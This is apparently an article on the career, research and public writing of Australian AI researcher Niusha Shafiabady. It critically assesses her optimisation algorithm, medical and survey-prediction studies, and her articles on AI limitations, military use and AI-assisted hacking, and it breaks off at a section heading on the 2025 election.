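# Niusha Shafiabady: career, research and public writing on artificial intelligence

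## Education and university posts

Niusha Shafiabady is a computational intelligence researcher at Australian Catholic University (ACU) in Sydney who also writes about artificial intelligence for general readers. In March 2026, ACU's staff page, *Professor Niusha Shafiabady*, listed her as a professor in the Peter Faber Business School, Head of Discipline for IT, and director of the Women in AI for Social Good Lab. She trained as an engineer in Tehran and worked at the University of Nottingham and Charles Darwin University before joining ACU. During her doctorate she devised an optimisation algorithm, a procedure that searches for the inputs that give the best value of a stated objective. She later developed Ai-Labz, a program for predictive data analysis.

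### Computational intelligence

Computational intelligence is a branch of AI built on neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary search. Engineers use it when they cannot write exact rules for a problem, or when an exact solution would take too long to compute and a good approximation is enough.

Shafiabady's entry in the CSAuthors bibliography of computer science, *Niusha Shafiabady*, includes a 2013 conference paper called *Using Neural Networks as Pipeline Defect Classifiers*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training compares the network's output with the right answer over many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For example, a network trained on thousands of sensor readings from oil pipes, each marked "sound"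 or "cracked" by inspectors, can then sort new readings.

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, a heating controller might have two rules, one to run at full power if the room is cold and another to run at 20% if it is comfortable. A room at 19°C might count as cold to degree 0.3 and comfortable to degree 0.7. Both rules then apply in proportion, so the heater runs at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20, or 44% of full power. An ordinary thermostat would switch the heater fully on or off at a set temperature.

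Shafiabady and Nekoui (2009), in *Optimal Evolutionary-Based Deployment of Mobile Sensor Networks*, used particle swarm optimisation to position mobile sensors so that they cover an area well without using too much energy. In this method, each candidate solution is a "particle" that moves through the space of possible solutions. A particle usually moves toward the best position it has found and the best that any of its neighbours has found. Shafiabady and Nekoui chose the "fully informed" variant, in which the best positions of all the neighbours influence the particle at once. Researchers generally group particle swarm optimisation with evolutionary search, which scores a population of candidate solutions and uses the better ones to produce the next round, although the resemblance is loose because particles do not reproduce or die.

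### Degrees in Tehran

According to Stannard's *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, a feature that ACU republished in 2026, Shafiabady was born in Tehran and took all her degrees there. She began with an honours degree in software engineering, followed by a master's in mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering, electronics and computing to build things like robots. She started to work seriously on AI algorithms during her master's. Her doctorate was in electrical engineering, specialising in control and systems, the study of how to keep a machine or an industrial plant in a desired state by measuring what it does and correcting it. Control engineers often look for the settings that make the error smallest, which is an optimisation problem, and she wrote the code for her own algorithm as part of the PhD.

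It is less clear which university awarded each degree. Stannard names only one, "Tehran University", for the software engineering degree. *Niusha Shafiabady*, her author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists the Tehran Science and Research Branch of Azad University next to the subject "Electrical Engineering- Control and Systems". Azad is a large private university with branches across Iran, separate from the state-run University of Tehran. The profile does not give the level of the degree, but the subject is that of her doctorate, so Azad very probably awarded the PhD. Stannard is the only source for where Shafiabady took her first degree, and "Tehran University" could mean the University of Tehran or, loosely, a university in Tehran. Neither source names a university for the master's.

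Nor do they give any graduation years. The 2009 sensor paper is the earliest in the CSAuthors list, and it covers optimisation by a population of candidates, a subject close to that of her doctorate, so she was plausibly a doctoral student or recent graduate at the time. Her Conversation profile lists 23 years in the computational intelligence industry and 15 years in academic leadership. It mentions a 2021 award and her post at Charles Darwin University, which she left in 2024, so it was probably written between those years. That would mean she started working in industry between about 1998 and 2001 and took her first leadership post between about 2006 and 2009. If the figures are right, she was working in industry long before her first listed paper, perhaps while studying. However, the figures are her own, and she does not say which jobs she is counting.

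### The University of Nottingham

After the doctorate, Shafiabady worked at several universities. Stannard names only Nottingham and does not give the campus, job title or years. Nottingham is an English university that also teaches in Malaysia and China, so the post could have been in any of the three countries.

The affiliations of Shafiabady's co-authors suggest a link to Malaysia. *Using unsupervised clustering approach to train the Support Vector Machine* (Shafiabady, Lee and colleagues, 2016) deals with sorting texts by topic. A support vector machine learns to separate two classes of items by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and it normally needs many examples that people have already labelled. Because such labelled collections are often missing, the paper uses clustering, which groups similar documents without labels. Two of the co-authors, Isa and Rajkumar,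 gave their address in an earlier paper with Woo, *Pipeline Defect Detection Using Support Vector Machines*, as the School of Electrical and Electronic Engineering at Nottingham's Malaysia Campus in Semenyih, south of Kuala Lumpur. A third co-author, Kallimani, worked at the same campus.

The subjects also match. Isa and Rajkumar's group was trying to detect faults in oil and gas pipes with machine learning, and Shafiabady's 2013 paper applies neural networks to pipeline defects. She most likely worked at the Malaysia Campus in the early or middle 2010s. This is an inference, since people also write papers with colleagues on other campuses, and the publications alone don't establish when she arrived or left.

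The Conversation lists a postgraduate certificate in pedagogy from Nottingham for Shafiabady. She probably taught there, because universities mostly run such courses for their own lecturers. Stannard's remark that she completed all her study in Tehran is consistent with the certificate only if he meant her degrees. She is also a Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body (now part of Advance HE) that awards fellowships to university teachers who show that they meet a national standard. The fellowship is professional recognition for teaching and involves no further degree.

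### Torrens and Charles Darwin University

According to Stannard, Shafiabady arrived in Australia in 2018. Her first post there seems to have been at Torrens University Australia, a private university based in Adelaide, although none of her profiles mentions it.

Shafiabady probably held a post at Torrens University from some point after 2018, but the evidence is indirect. The Torrens research repository lists *The application of artificial intelligence (AI) techniques to identify frailty* (Ambagtsheer, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2020), a study of records from residential aged care. University repositories collect the work of their own staff, but any of the five authors could account for the listing. *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to predict organizational agility* (Shafiabady, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues, 2023) is slightly stronger evidence. It numbers the authors' institutions, which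 journals usually do in the order of the author list. Charles Darwin University is first, and the design and creative technology department of Torrens in Sydney is second. This order fits Shafiabady, the first author, having moved from Torrens to Charles Darwin while the paper was in progress, but it would also appear if the Torrens address belonged to the second author, Hadjinicolaou. Shafiabady was also a finalist for a women's innovation award in South Australia in 2020, which places her in the right part of the country for a post at Torrens.

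Her next post, at Charles Darwin University, is well documented. The university has its main campus in Darwin, in the Northern Territory, and a smaller one in Sydney. Its page on her, *Associate Prof Niusha Shafi Abady*, lists her as an associate professor in the Faculty of Science and Technology at the Sydney campus. In Australia, that rank is directly below full professor. The 2023 paper, published on 10 May of that year, gives the faculty's address in Haymarket, in central Sydney, so she had joined by then.

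She moved to ACU between June and December 2024, keeping the rank of associate professor. That year she also began to publish articles for general readers. The December limit comes from a 2024 speaker profile, Health Translation Queensland's *Niusha Safiabady*, which lists her as associate professor at ACU and adjunct associate professor at Charles Darwin. An adjunct keeps a formal tie to a university, often to go on supervising students or finish joint research, without being on its regular staff.

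### Professor and head of discipline at ACU

At ACU, information technology is part of the business school. A head of discipline in an Australian university is usually responsible for the courses and teaching staff of one subject within a larger school. ACU accredits Shafiabady as a full supervisor of research degrees. It lists her fields as computational intelligence, evolutionary optimisation, intelligent systems, explainable AI (methods that show which features of the input led a model to its output) and quantum machine learning.

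She is now a professor. Her web profiles place the promotion only roughly, between October 2025 and March 2026. ACU's *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, the earlier version of Stannard's feature, still described her as an associate professor in October 2025. The 2026 version is almost identical but gives her title as "Professor", as did her staff page by March 2026.

The later limit on the date of her promotion is safer than the earlier one, because ACU does not update all its pages at once. In March 2026 the laboratory's page still listed her as an associate professor, while the staff page already had her new title. The October feature could also have been out of date, so the promotion could have come somewhat earlier. The Lowy Institute has published two versions of her biography, one with each title, and both list her as Head of Discipline, so she had probably taken on that job before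 the promotion.

### The Women in AI for Social Good Lab

Shafiabady directs the laboratory and speaks of having helped to found it, telling Stannard that "we have set up" the lab. The October 2025 version of the feature includes the same words, so the lab was founded between her arrival in the second half of 2024 and October 2025.

According to ACU's *Women in AI for Social Good*, women lead the lab's teams, which draw on engineering, data science, business and policy. The lab works on mining safety, disaster management, behaviour analysis and algorithmic fairness, meaning whether a system treats different groups of people equitably. Its most concrete priority project is anomaly detection for mines, in which software learns the normal readings and raises an alarm when new ones depart from them. The other two, "AI-human relationship mapping" for ethical governance and strategic uses of AI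 for the common good, are much vaguer. The lab also mentors early-career women researchers, runs community outreach on digital literacy, and campaigns for global standards in ethical AI and for the protection of creative rights.

ACU's page on the lab features two experts, Shafiabady and Jo Ingold, a professor of human resource management who studies employment services and inclusion at work. The page lists no papers, funders or finished systems, so it is evidence of the lab's plans but gives little information about its work so far.

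### How far to trust the profiles

Most of the dozen or so biographies of Shafiabady that turn up in a search are copies of two short texts. The older one describes her as "an internationally recognised expert in the field of Computational Intelligence" and ends with her "ultimate vision" of using AI to improve human life. Charles Darwin University, Health Translation Queensland, the news site Independent Australia and the *Author Biographies* of a journal from the publisher MDPI all carry it. The Lowy Institute has a shortened version that adds her ACU roles.

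The newer text is the one on ACU's staff page. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Professor Niusha Shafiabady* reproduces it with its errors, including the phrase "at ACU at Australian Catholic University" and a space before a comma. It also keeps the invitation to prospective research students, which makes sense only on a university's website.

Organisations ask speakers and contributors for a biography and publish what they receive. There is nothing improper in this, but it means that half a dozen websites calling her internationally recognised count as one claim, most likely her own. Her Higher Education Academy fellowship also appears in the same sentence from page to page. The repetition is not further evidence of the fellowship, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

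According to her longer profile on The Conversation, Shafiabady has been a dean, an associate head of school, a chief executive and a chief scientific advisor, has played significant roles in grants worth US$3.3 million, and has supervised more than 11 research students. Her other profiles leave out these claims. The posts are listed without employers or years, so readers can't check them. The supervision claim has some outside support, since ACU accredits her as a full supervisor and would be unlikely to do so if she had no supervising experience.

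The Charles Darwin University and ACU pages are good evidence for her posts there, because a university knows whom it employs and in what role, but they are much weaker evidence for anything before she arrived. For the earlier years, her publications are the best check, because journals and conference organisers recorded them at the time. *Niusha Shafiabady* lists at least 11 papers between 2009 and 2025 but omits the 2023 paper on organisational agility, so the true number is higher. Charles Darwin University also spells her name "Shafi Abady" and Health Translation Queensland spells it "Safiabady", so searches under those spellings may find more.

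## Research, the optimisation algorithm and work with industry

Most of Shafiabady's papers apply existing machine learning methods to practical problems, such as reading a scan or predicting which students will lose interest. The optimisation algorithm from her doctorate, by contrast, is a general method of her own. It is population-based, like the particle swarm method that she and Nekoui used to position sensors in 2009.

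### How a population-based search works

A population-based search has four parts. The objective is a number to minimise or maximise, such as the energy a pump wastes. The candidate solutions are a set of guesses, often random at the start. An update rule moves the guesses using the scores found so far. A stopping rule ends the search, for example after a fixed number of rounds or when the best score stops improving.

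This illustration is much simpler than any algorithm in real use. Suppose a pump wastes (x − 6)² watts at speed setting x. The program does not have this formula, so it can only try a setting and measure the waste. It starts with the guesses 1, 4 and 9. In each of three rounds, every guess moves halfway towards the one that currently wastes least.

| Round | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C | Best setting | Waste (watts) |
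|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.875 | 6.5 | 5.875 | 0.016 |

The result, 5.875, is close to the ideal setting of 6. A program that stopped at the first round without improvement would have finished in round 2 with 6.5. The starting guesses matter even more. Guesses that started at 1, 2 and 3 would close in on 3 and never reach 6, because guesses that only move towards each other cannot leave their starting range. Particle swarm optimisation adds momentum and random variation so particles can overshoot and explore.

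Many real objectives also have local minima, which are points better than everything nearby but not the best overall. A local method finds the bottom of whichever dip it starts in, while a global method is designed to leave that dip and search for a deeper one.

### The Shafiabady-Teshnehlab algorithm

In *ST (Shafiabady-Teshnehlab) optimization algorithm*, a chapter in a book on swarm intelligence, Shafiabady (2018) presented her algorithm as a local swarm method inspired by the motion of air molecules. She told Stannard that the idea first came to her at age eight, in a science lesson on how sound travels. This is consistent with the chapter, since sound travels through air when molecules push on their neighbours. She first got the code to work well after midnight one night during her PhD.

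Like other swarm algorithms, ST repeatedly updates the values that make up each particle. The chapter's abstract does not give the formula for the update, and the analogy with air is too loose to derive it from. Particles influence one another in both ST and particle swarm optimisation, so the two methods must differ in this formula.

Shafiabady claims that ST needs far fewer iterations than other local methods to find a local minimum, that its results are more precise, and that they do not get worse as the number of unknowns grows. The one shortcoming she gives is that a local method is sensitive to where its particles start. The abstract includes neither test figures nor the names of the algorithms she compared with ST.

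The first claim is hard to judge without those figures, because a method can use few iterations and still be slow if each one takes a lot of computation. The third claim is the most ambitious. With ten possible values for each unknown, two unknowns give 100 combinations and ten give 10 billion, which is why most searches get much harder as unknowns are added. A local method avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't search the whole space. The third claim is therefore plausible for smooth problems with a good starting point, but unlikely to hold in general.

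The evidence for a patent is weaker than the evidence for the algorithm. Her profile on The Conversation calls her the inventor of a "European patented optimization algorithm named after herself", and her newer biography, on the Australian Institute of International Affairs website, also calls the algorithm patented. The older biography, in Australian Catholic University's *Associate Professor Niusha Shafiabady*, mentions the algorithm but not a patent. None of the three gives a patent number or year, and web searches turn up no record of a patent.

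Her own profiles are therefore the only evidence for the patent, though it may still exist. European law does not allow patents on mathematical methods as such, so a patent would probably cover a technical use of the algorithm, perhaps under a title that a search for the algorithm's name would miss. Searching the European Patent Office's register by inventor would settle whether the patent exists.

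### Diagnosing lung disease from ultrasound

In 2024 Shafiabady was sixth of eight authors on a study of a neural network trained to diagnose lung disease from ultrasound videos. Researchers at United International University in Bangladesh led the work, according to Charles Darwin University's *Researchers train AI to diagnose lung diseases*. She contributed to the methodology, supervision, validation and editing.

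The team used COVIDx-US, a public collection of lung ultrasound videos from nine sources, sorted into COVID-19, pneumonia, other lung diseases and normal. A healthy lung usually shows evenly spaced horizontal lines on ultrasound. Diseased lungs tend to show vertical streaks, in severe cases so many that the whole lung looks white. The researchers removed logos and numbers from the frames, added flipped and rotated copies to enlarge the collection, and trained a two-stage network. The first stage detects shapes within each frame, and the second carries information forward from frame to frame to pick up changes over the course of the video.

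The network classified 96.57% of the test cases correctly, compared with 92.03% for the best of ten standard image networks and 94.27% for the best of three transformers, a newer type of network.

A hospital should probably expect accuracy below 96.57%. The team adjusted the design in eleven rounds, changing settings such as filter size, and the best test accuracy it reported rose from 92.02% in the first round to 96.57% in the last. When researchers choose settings by their test scores, some of the gain may be luck with those particular videos. Accuracy was also lower on the separate source collections, at about 88% on one and 82% on the weakest. The team attributed this to the small number of videos in each, but it could also reflect differences between scanners and hospitals.

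The study used XAI in two ways. The first was a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a frame that contributed most to the diagnosis. Each filter in the network produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the frame. The program calculates how much the score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia would rise if each number rose slightly. It keeps the positive effects, multiplies each by its number in the grid and adds up the results for each place across all the filters. The places with the highest totals appear brightest.

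Shafiabady told Charles Darwin University that the system "shows doctors why it made certain decisions using visuals like heatmaps". This slightly overstates what a heatmap does, because it shows only where the evidence was, and a doctor still has to work out what about that area counted as a sign of disease. The network also produces a heatmap when its diagnosis is wrong, but the map is useful for catching some errors, for instance if the bright area is on a label at the edge of the picture.

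The second method turned the bright area into nine measurements, such as its perimeter and how elongated it is, and set ranges for each disease. If at least seven of the nine fall within the ranges for pneumonia, the program labels the frame as pneumonia. Doctors can check rules like this by hand, and three doctors reviewed the ranges. However, the published pneumonia range for "sphericity", 0.136 to 1.507, is clearly wrong, because no shape can score above 1. The upper limit was probably meant to be 0.1507, which would fit between the ranges for COVID-19 and other diseases. As printed, the pneumonia range includes the entire range for healthy lungs.

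The team tested these rules on 20 videos and reported that they gave the right result for every one, although its breakdown by disease adds up to only 18. The test was small, and the videos seem to come from the same collection as the ranges.

### Explaining graph neural networks

Heatmaps suit pictures, but some data is in the form of a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. A molecule, for example, is a graph of atoms joined by bonds. A graph neural network updates the numbers stored at each point by combining them with the numbers at neighbouring points, then uses the result to classify a point or the whole graph. In *Reliable and Faithful Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for the links responsible for a given classification. Shafiabady was the fourth of five authors.

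The method first hides one link at a time and measures how much the network's prediction changes. The links with the largest effects form a reference explanation. Doing this for every new graph would be slow, so the researchers trained a second network, the generator, to produce explanations directly. They trained a third network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generated explanations from the reference ones, and trained the generator to make them hard to tell apart. In the improved version, the generator also receives the original network's classification, and training penalises it if the original network would give a different output based on its explanation.

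The main test was whether the original network gives the same answer when it receives only the explanation. On BA-Shapes, an artificial dataset, with nine links per explanation, the improved method scored 100% and the best rival 97%. These scores move in steps of about 1/34, so there were probably only 34 test cases and the two methods differed on one of them. On Tree-Cycles, another artificial dataset, the rival method OrphicX was more accurate for explanations of eight to ten links.

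Li and colleagues report clearer gains for the improved method on two collections of real molecules, but the explanations in those tests kept between 50% and 90% of the links. A chemist learns little from an explanation that keeps 70% of a molecule's bonds. The reference explanations are also limited, because hiding links one at a time can miss two links that matter only in combination.

### Surveys of organisations and students

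Shafiabady is listed more prominently as an author on a group of papers that apply machine learning to surveys. In 2023 she was first author of a study in which she and her colleagues tried to predict organisational agility, or how quickly an organisation adapts to change. They had 44 responses from people working in Australian organisations, from which they generated synthetic data (artificial records with similar statistical patterns).

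She was also first author of a 2024 follow-up, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for improving organisational regility*, which used SHAP, an XAI method, to rank the features behind such predictions. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of agility with no information about a firm, 60% given its size, 70% given its industry and 90% given both. Size adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 15. Industry adds 20 or 30, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full rise of 40 points.

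In one of the paper's two scenarios, the model relied most on legislation, globalisation and immature processes, but this does not show that changing them would make an organisation more agile.

Shafiabady, Koo and five co-authors (2025) applied a similar approach to students in *Predicting postgraduate student engagement using artificial intelligence (AI)*, with Shafiabady as first author. The team sent out 200 surveys, received 121 responses and used 96 of them. It applied five methods of generating synthetic data and compared eight learning algorithms, which reached an accuracy of up to 85%. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tool uses enrolment information to pinpoint disengagement* (2025), the tool uses basic facts such as age, country of origin, employment and time in Australia to predict five kinds of engagement: personal, academic, intellectual, social and professional.

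The 85% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the tool rated most of the students "high risk". If 80% of a group is high risk, a program that gives everyone that label is right 80% of the time. The team also measured sensitivity (how well a model finds the students at risk) and specificity (how well it clears the others), which would be better figures to judge the tool by.

The sample is also narrow. Times Higher Education reports that most respondents were South Asian students taking health master's degrees at one city campus, and that Shafiabady expected a different sample to give different results. Synthetic records cannot fix this, because they contain no information about students who were never surveyed. She hopes to turn the tool into a product for other universities. It would first need testing on their students, especially because country of origin is one of its inputs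 and a pattern from one campus could lead it to flag whole nationalities elsewhere.

### Ai-Labz

Ai-Labz is a program for people who want predictions from their data without building a model themselves. ACU's older biography calls it a "simple" tool. The *Author Biographies* page links it to the website of CognoBit, a company that Software Review's directory entry *Ai-Labz by CognoBit* places in Australia. The entry lists no price and has too few ratings for a score.

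In 2020, the program made Shafiabady a finalist for the Winnovation award in South Australia. In 2021, she was a finalist in the "AI in Defence" category of the Women in AI awards for Australia and New Zealand. Her profile on The Conversation lists both results but does not mention a defence project. The Australian Institute of International Affairs credits her with a second tool, which answers questions securely and is meant to help people use AI safely.

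None of these sources names a customer. Only Stannard describes a specific use, writing that Ai-Labz recently "developed an AI system" for diagnosing lung diseases from scans. This seems to be the 2024 ultrasound study, but that study doesn't mention Ai-Labz and describes a network that the researchers designed for the purpose. Stannard most likely treated two separate pieces of Shafiabady's work as one.

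### Industry applications

Shafiabady's profile on The Conversation lists a dozen areas in which she has created decision-making systems. Stannard adds coal mines, bridges and beer production. Some of these areas match published research, including papers listed with her chapter in ACU's online repository.

| Application | Evidence beyond the profiles |
|---|---|
| Pipeline failure | 2013 conference paper on neural networks |
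| Disease prediction | 2024 lung study (sixth of eight authors); 2020 frailty study (second of five) |
| Mine safety | 2024 comparison of ten algorithms for gas warning systems (second of seven) |
| Bridge safety | Three papers on monitoring structures, 2024–2025, one of them on Saigon Bridge (third of five) |
| Loan repayment; oil and share prices; returns on national investment | None found |
| Detainee rehabilitation | None found |
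| Wind and floods; power plant leaks and explosions; hybrid energy storage | None found |
| Positioning of cranes and police cameras | None found |
| Beer production | None found |

The bridge work is the most specific because it concerns a named structure. Two of the three papers use a convolutional network, a type often used for images, to analyse the "loss factor", which measures how quickly a structure absorbs the energy of its vibrations. Damage can change the loss factor, so a shift in it may be an early warning of damage.

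A published study is evidence that she worked on a problem, but not that a company adopted the result, and the profiles name no clients. The closest they come is the heading "Department of Justice" above the work on detainees, but several countries and Australian states have a department with that name. Published error rates would matter most for the detainee work, since a wrong prediction about rehabilitation could affect how officials treat a prisoner.

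The other projects may still have happened despite the missing evidence. Consultants often sign confidentiality agreements, and a bank or trading firm has good reason to keep a useful model secret. The entries could also cover anything from a system in daily use to a student project. The US$3.3 million in grants is hard to assess too, because her profile does not name the funders or the projects the money supported.

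## Articles for general readers, 2024 to 2026

Before Shafiabady wrote articles for the public, Charles Darwin University was offering her to journalists as an expert. The university's media team promotes research and handles requests for expert commentary. When a subject is in the news, the team sends out a page with a few quotable remarks from an academic and a phone number for interviews.

The earliest page about her for general readers seems to be Charles Darwin University's *Why eXplainable Artificial Intelligence should be used to predict Australia's unemployment rate* (26 May 2023). Unemployment had just risen to 3.7%, above the 3.5% forecasters expected. Shafiabady suggested that economists use XAI to identify the causes of unemployment and to test changes in interest rates. This overstates what XAI can do because, as in her agility study, the factors a model relies on may not be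 causes.

That September, she was more worried in Charles Darwin University's *Meta's AI updates foreshadow a future where we abandon the physical world* (2023). She expected companies to give people tools for building their own "infinite universes", and wasn't sure this would be good for the next generation. She also doubted that everything Meta called AI was AI, and advised readers to question any system that looks like a set of "if-then" rules. That test is too strict, because rule-based programs have been part of AI for decades and the fuzzy logic used in her own field consists of such rules.

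### Writing for The Conversation

In January 2024 the university put her forward again, to comment on regulation, and in February she published an article in The Conversation. The site pairs academics with professional journalists, who edit their work. According to The Conversation's *Resources for media*, every article carries a statement of possible conflicts of interest, and authors give final approval. Shafiabady is therefore responsible for what her articles say, including any wording chosen by an editor.

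It is unclear whether she proposed her articles or an editor asked for them. Misha Ketchell, the editor of The Conversation, writes in its *Impact Report* (2026) that his staff ask academics every day to write about issues in the news. Universities have reasons to encourage academics to write such articles. They and other research partners provided 39% of the site's revenue in 2025, according to its *Stakeholder Report 2025*. Charles Darwin University's research portal also lists one of her articles for The Strategist among her research outputs.

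No source gives Shafiabady's own reasons for writing for the press. The closest is her remark to Stannard, "My motivation is to demystify AI", but she was talking about her research and laboratory. Stannard adds that Shafiabady wants the people who use AI every day to understand it, which fits the articles well.

She may have had an account with The Conversation before 2024, but there is no sign of an earlier article. An automatically compiled list of her articles links to two profiles of her on the site, numbered 1166710 and 1456138. If the site numbers profiles in order, the first could be much older. However, academics can have a profile without publishing anything. The earliest article on the list is from May 2024, but her February article is missing from it, so earlier ones could be missing too.

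### Little-known uses of AI

In her February 2024 survey article in The Conversation, Shafiabady mainly argues that chatbots and image generators get the attention while older kinds of AI do a lot of work unnoticed. She mentions software that coordinates flights and trains, adjusts traffic lights, steers robot vacuum cleaners and controls car suspension. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, an algorithm helps physicists analyse collisions. Another algorithm had recently found its first "potentially hazardous" asteroid. A British start-up used AI to brew custom beers.

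One of her medical examples is Every Cure, an American non-profit that looks for new uses for existing drugs. She writes that its algorithms search medical databases for matches between drugs and diseases, but she doesn't explain what makes a match. For example, one study might show that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another that the same protein is overactive in a rare disease. A program that connects the two findings can suggest the drug for testing. Researchers already know a good deal about the safety of an approved drug, so repurposing one can save years.

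The last part is about weapons. Shafiabady writes that AI could help non-experts make dangerous viruses, and that armed forces can use it to plan operations, guide missiles, detect submarines and track terrorist groups. She ends by calling for responsible use and well-designed regulation.

The survey shows well how broad the field is, but it explains little about how anything works. It also puts very different programs under one name. A route planner can find the quickest road by searching a map, without learning from examples, so many of the faults she described later that year would not apply to it.

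### AI in war

Shafiabady next wrote *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) for The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank. The article appeared on 17 May, a month after news that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza.

Shafiabady explains how developers build a system that finds enemy soldiers on video. They train it on many videos of soldiers, and it learns to associate soldiers with features such as uniforms, long objects (rifles) and ways of moving. They then test it on new videos. She writes that, from the same data, a good expert might reach 95% accuracy on a civilian task and a mediocre one 70%, and she asks whether 95% is enough for life-and-death decisions. A farmer digging a drainage ditch might look like a soldier digging a trench. Enemies will also try to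 fool the system, and may stop behaving in the ways it learned to look for.

An accuracy of 95% is a worse problem than she makes it sound, because soldiers may be rare among the people the system monitors. If it monitors 100 soldiers and 9,900 civilians and classifies 95% of each group correctly, it flags 95 soldiers and 495 civilians as soldiers, so about five in six of those flagged are civilians.

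### "AI is not a magic wand"

In June 2024 Shafiabady described four built-in faults of AI in an article for The Conversation that the South African technology site Stuff republished. She opens with three failures: a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner that gave customers poisonous recipes, a New York City chatbot that advised people to break the law, and Google's AI Overview, which told people to eat rocks.

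The first fault is that a system trained on past data often goes wrong when it encounters something new. Her example is a military autopilot that cannot "see" an obstacle because nothing like it was in the training data.

In this worked example with invented numbers, a grower trains a camera system to sort ripe apples from unripe ones. All the training apples are of a red variety, so the system learns that red means ripe. It does well on 1,000 test apples from the same orchard. The grower then sells it to a packing shed where half the apples are of a variety that stays green when ripe.

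| Apples | Ripe, sorted correctly | Unripe, sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 1,000 red variety | 480 of 500 | 490 of 500 | 97% |
| Shed: 500 red variety | 240 of 250 | 245 of 250 | 97% |
| Shed: 500 green variety | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Shed: all 1,000 | 240 of 500 | 495 of 500 | 73.5% |

The 97% was correct only for apples like those in the test. Testing more apples from the same orchard would not have exposed the problem.

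Shafiabady writes that developers can do little about this except try to train for every circumstance they know of. That is too pessimistic, because they can also test a system on data from other places before selling it, as the 2024 lung study did when it measured accuracy on separate collections. They can also program the system to pass unfamiliar cases to a person.

The second fault she describes is bias, which she attributes to unbalanced data. She argues that if the records used to train a crime-prediction system contain mostly people from group A, the system will make that group look more likely to commit crimes. This explanation is incomplete. If there are 900 records of group A and 100 of group B, and half the people in each group offended, the data give no basis for rating A as more dangerous, though the system will probably be less accurate about B. It will overestimate A's risk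 if the records exaggerate A's share of the offenders, for instance because the police patrol A's neighbourhoods more. She proposes balancing the data with the help of synthetic records, but this doesn't correct misleading records.

The third fault is that systems go out of date. A system that predicts a city's temperature gets worse after an extreme event changes the usual weather. Shafiabady's solution is "online" training, in which the system keeps learning from new data while in use, but she warns, citing chaos theory, that it "may get out of control". Chaos theory deals with systems in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. She doesn't show that online training goes wrong in this way, and a simpler danger is that the new data may be bad. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post abuse.

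The last fault is unsuitable data. If the training data label a person of 170 cm "tall", it is unclear how the system should classify someone of 169.5 cm. Shafiabady suggests adding a "medium" label, but this replaces one awkward boundary with two. Fuzzy logic would handle the problem better, because it would treat both people as tall to nearly the same degree, but oddly she leaves it out. Her other suggestion, to involve a subject expert when collecting the data, is sound.

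None of the four faults quite explains the rock-eating advice. Shafiabady best explained why chatbots make things up in Charles Darwin University's *Tips for using AI in real estate industry* (November 2024). She said that generative AI builds its answers from patterns in its training data and is trained to write sentences that make sense to people. The invented parts therefore read as smoothly as the true ones, so users have to check everything.

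### The four faults in 2026

The problem of models going out of date has shrunk the most, at least for chatbots. Many now search the web before they answer, so they can use today's news without new training. Web search is a third option besides the offline and online training in Shafiabady's article. It helps less with a specialised model, such as one that detects fraud from patterns that criminals keep changing.

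Systems also cope better with new problems. In August 2025, seven teams in a US government contest used AI to find 54 new software vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). This result is hard to explain as recall of the training data. In one sentence of the June article, Shafiabady describes an AI tool as a particular system for a particular problem. That description now looks dated, because a single model can write software, summarise contracts and plan a holiday.

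The first fault also persists in military AI. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a journal article from late 2025, lists overfitting among the limits of current systems. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. In March 2026, AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks* included a warning from the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, that fast targeting is dangerous "when you consider how inaccurate these models are". Shafiabady raised the same concern in 2024. Khlaaf gave no error rate, and her institute campaigns on the subject.

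Bias and unsuitable data come mostly from how people collect and label records, so better models don't remove them. It isn't clear that either problem has lessened. Models also still invent information. Melbourne Business School's *Five ways GenAI is like a deeply flawed human* describes a request to ChatGPT 5 for a poem in the style of a Colombian poet who never existed. The model produced elaborate poems and explained her style in detail.

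### Hacking

The Strategist published *Get ready for AI-supercharged hacking* in July 2024. Mamoun Alazab, a cybersecurity researcher, was probably a co-author, since the site's *Articles by* page for him also lists it.

The first of its two warnings is about spear-phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to one person. For example, a customer buys a tiramisu at a bakery and the next day gets a text message asking them to follow a link and rate the cake. The sender is a hacker who knows only the customer's phone number, the shop and what they bought. With generative AI, the hacker could also imitate a friend's writing style.

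The second, more original warning is that an AI assistant on a phone needs access to messages, contacts and perhaps photos, so a hacker who takes over the assistant can reach all of them at once. For example, they could read your emails about your brother's birthday and send you a link to the kind of present you were discussing.

The article puts the cost of cybercrime in Australia in 2019 at A$3.5 billion, including about A$1.9 billion that victims lost directly. The only remedy it offers is "increased vigilance", with governments publicising the danger. The article's examples are good, but this advice is weak, because even a vigilant person will notice little wrong with a message that reads exactly like a friend's. Ringing the friend, or limiting what the assistant can read, would help more.

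AI has also taken on a larger role in hacking than Shafiabady foresaw in the article, which described people using AI to deceive other people. By October 2025, Schneier on Security was describing AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack by themselves.

### The 2025 election

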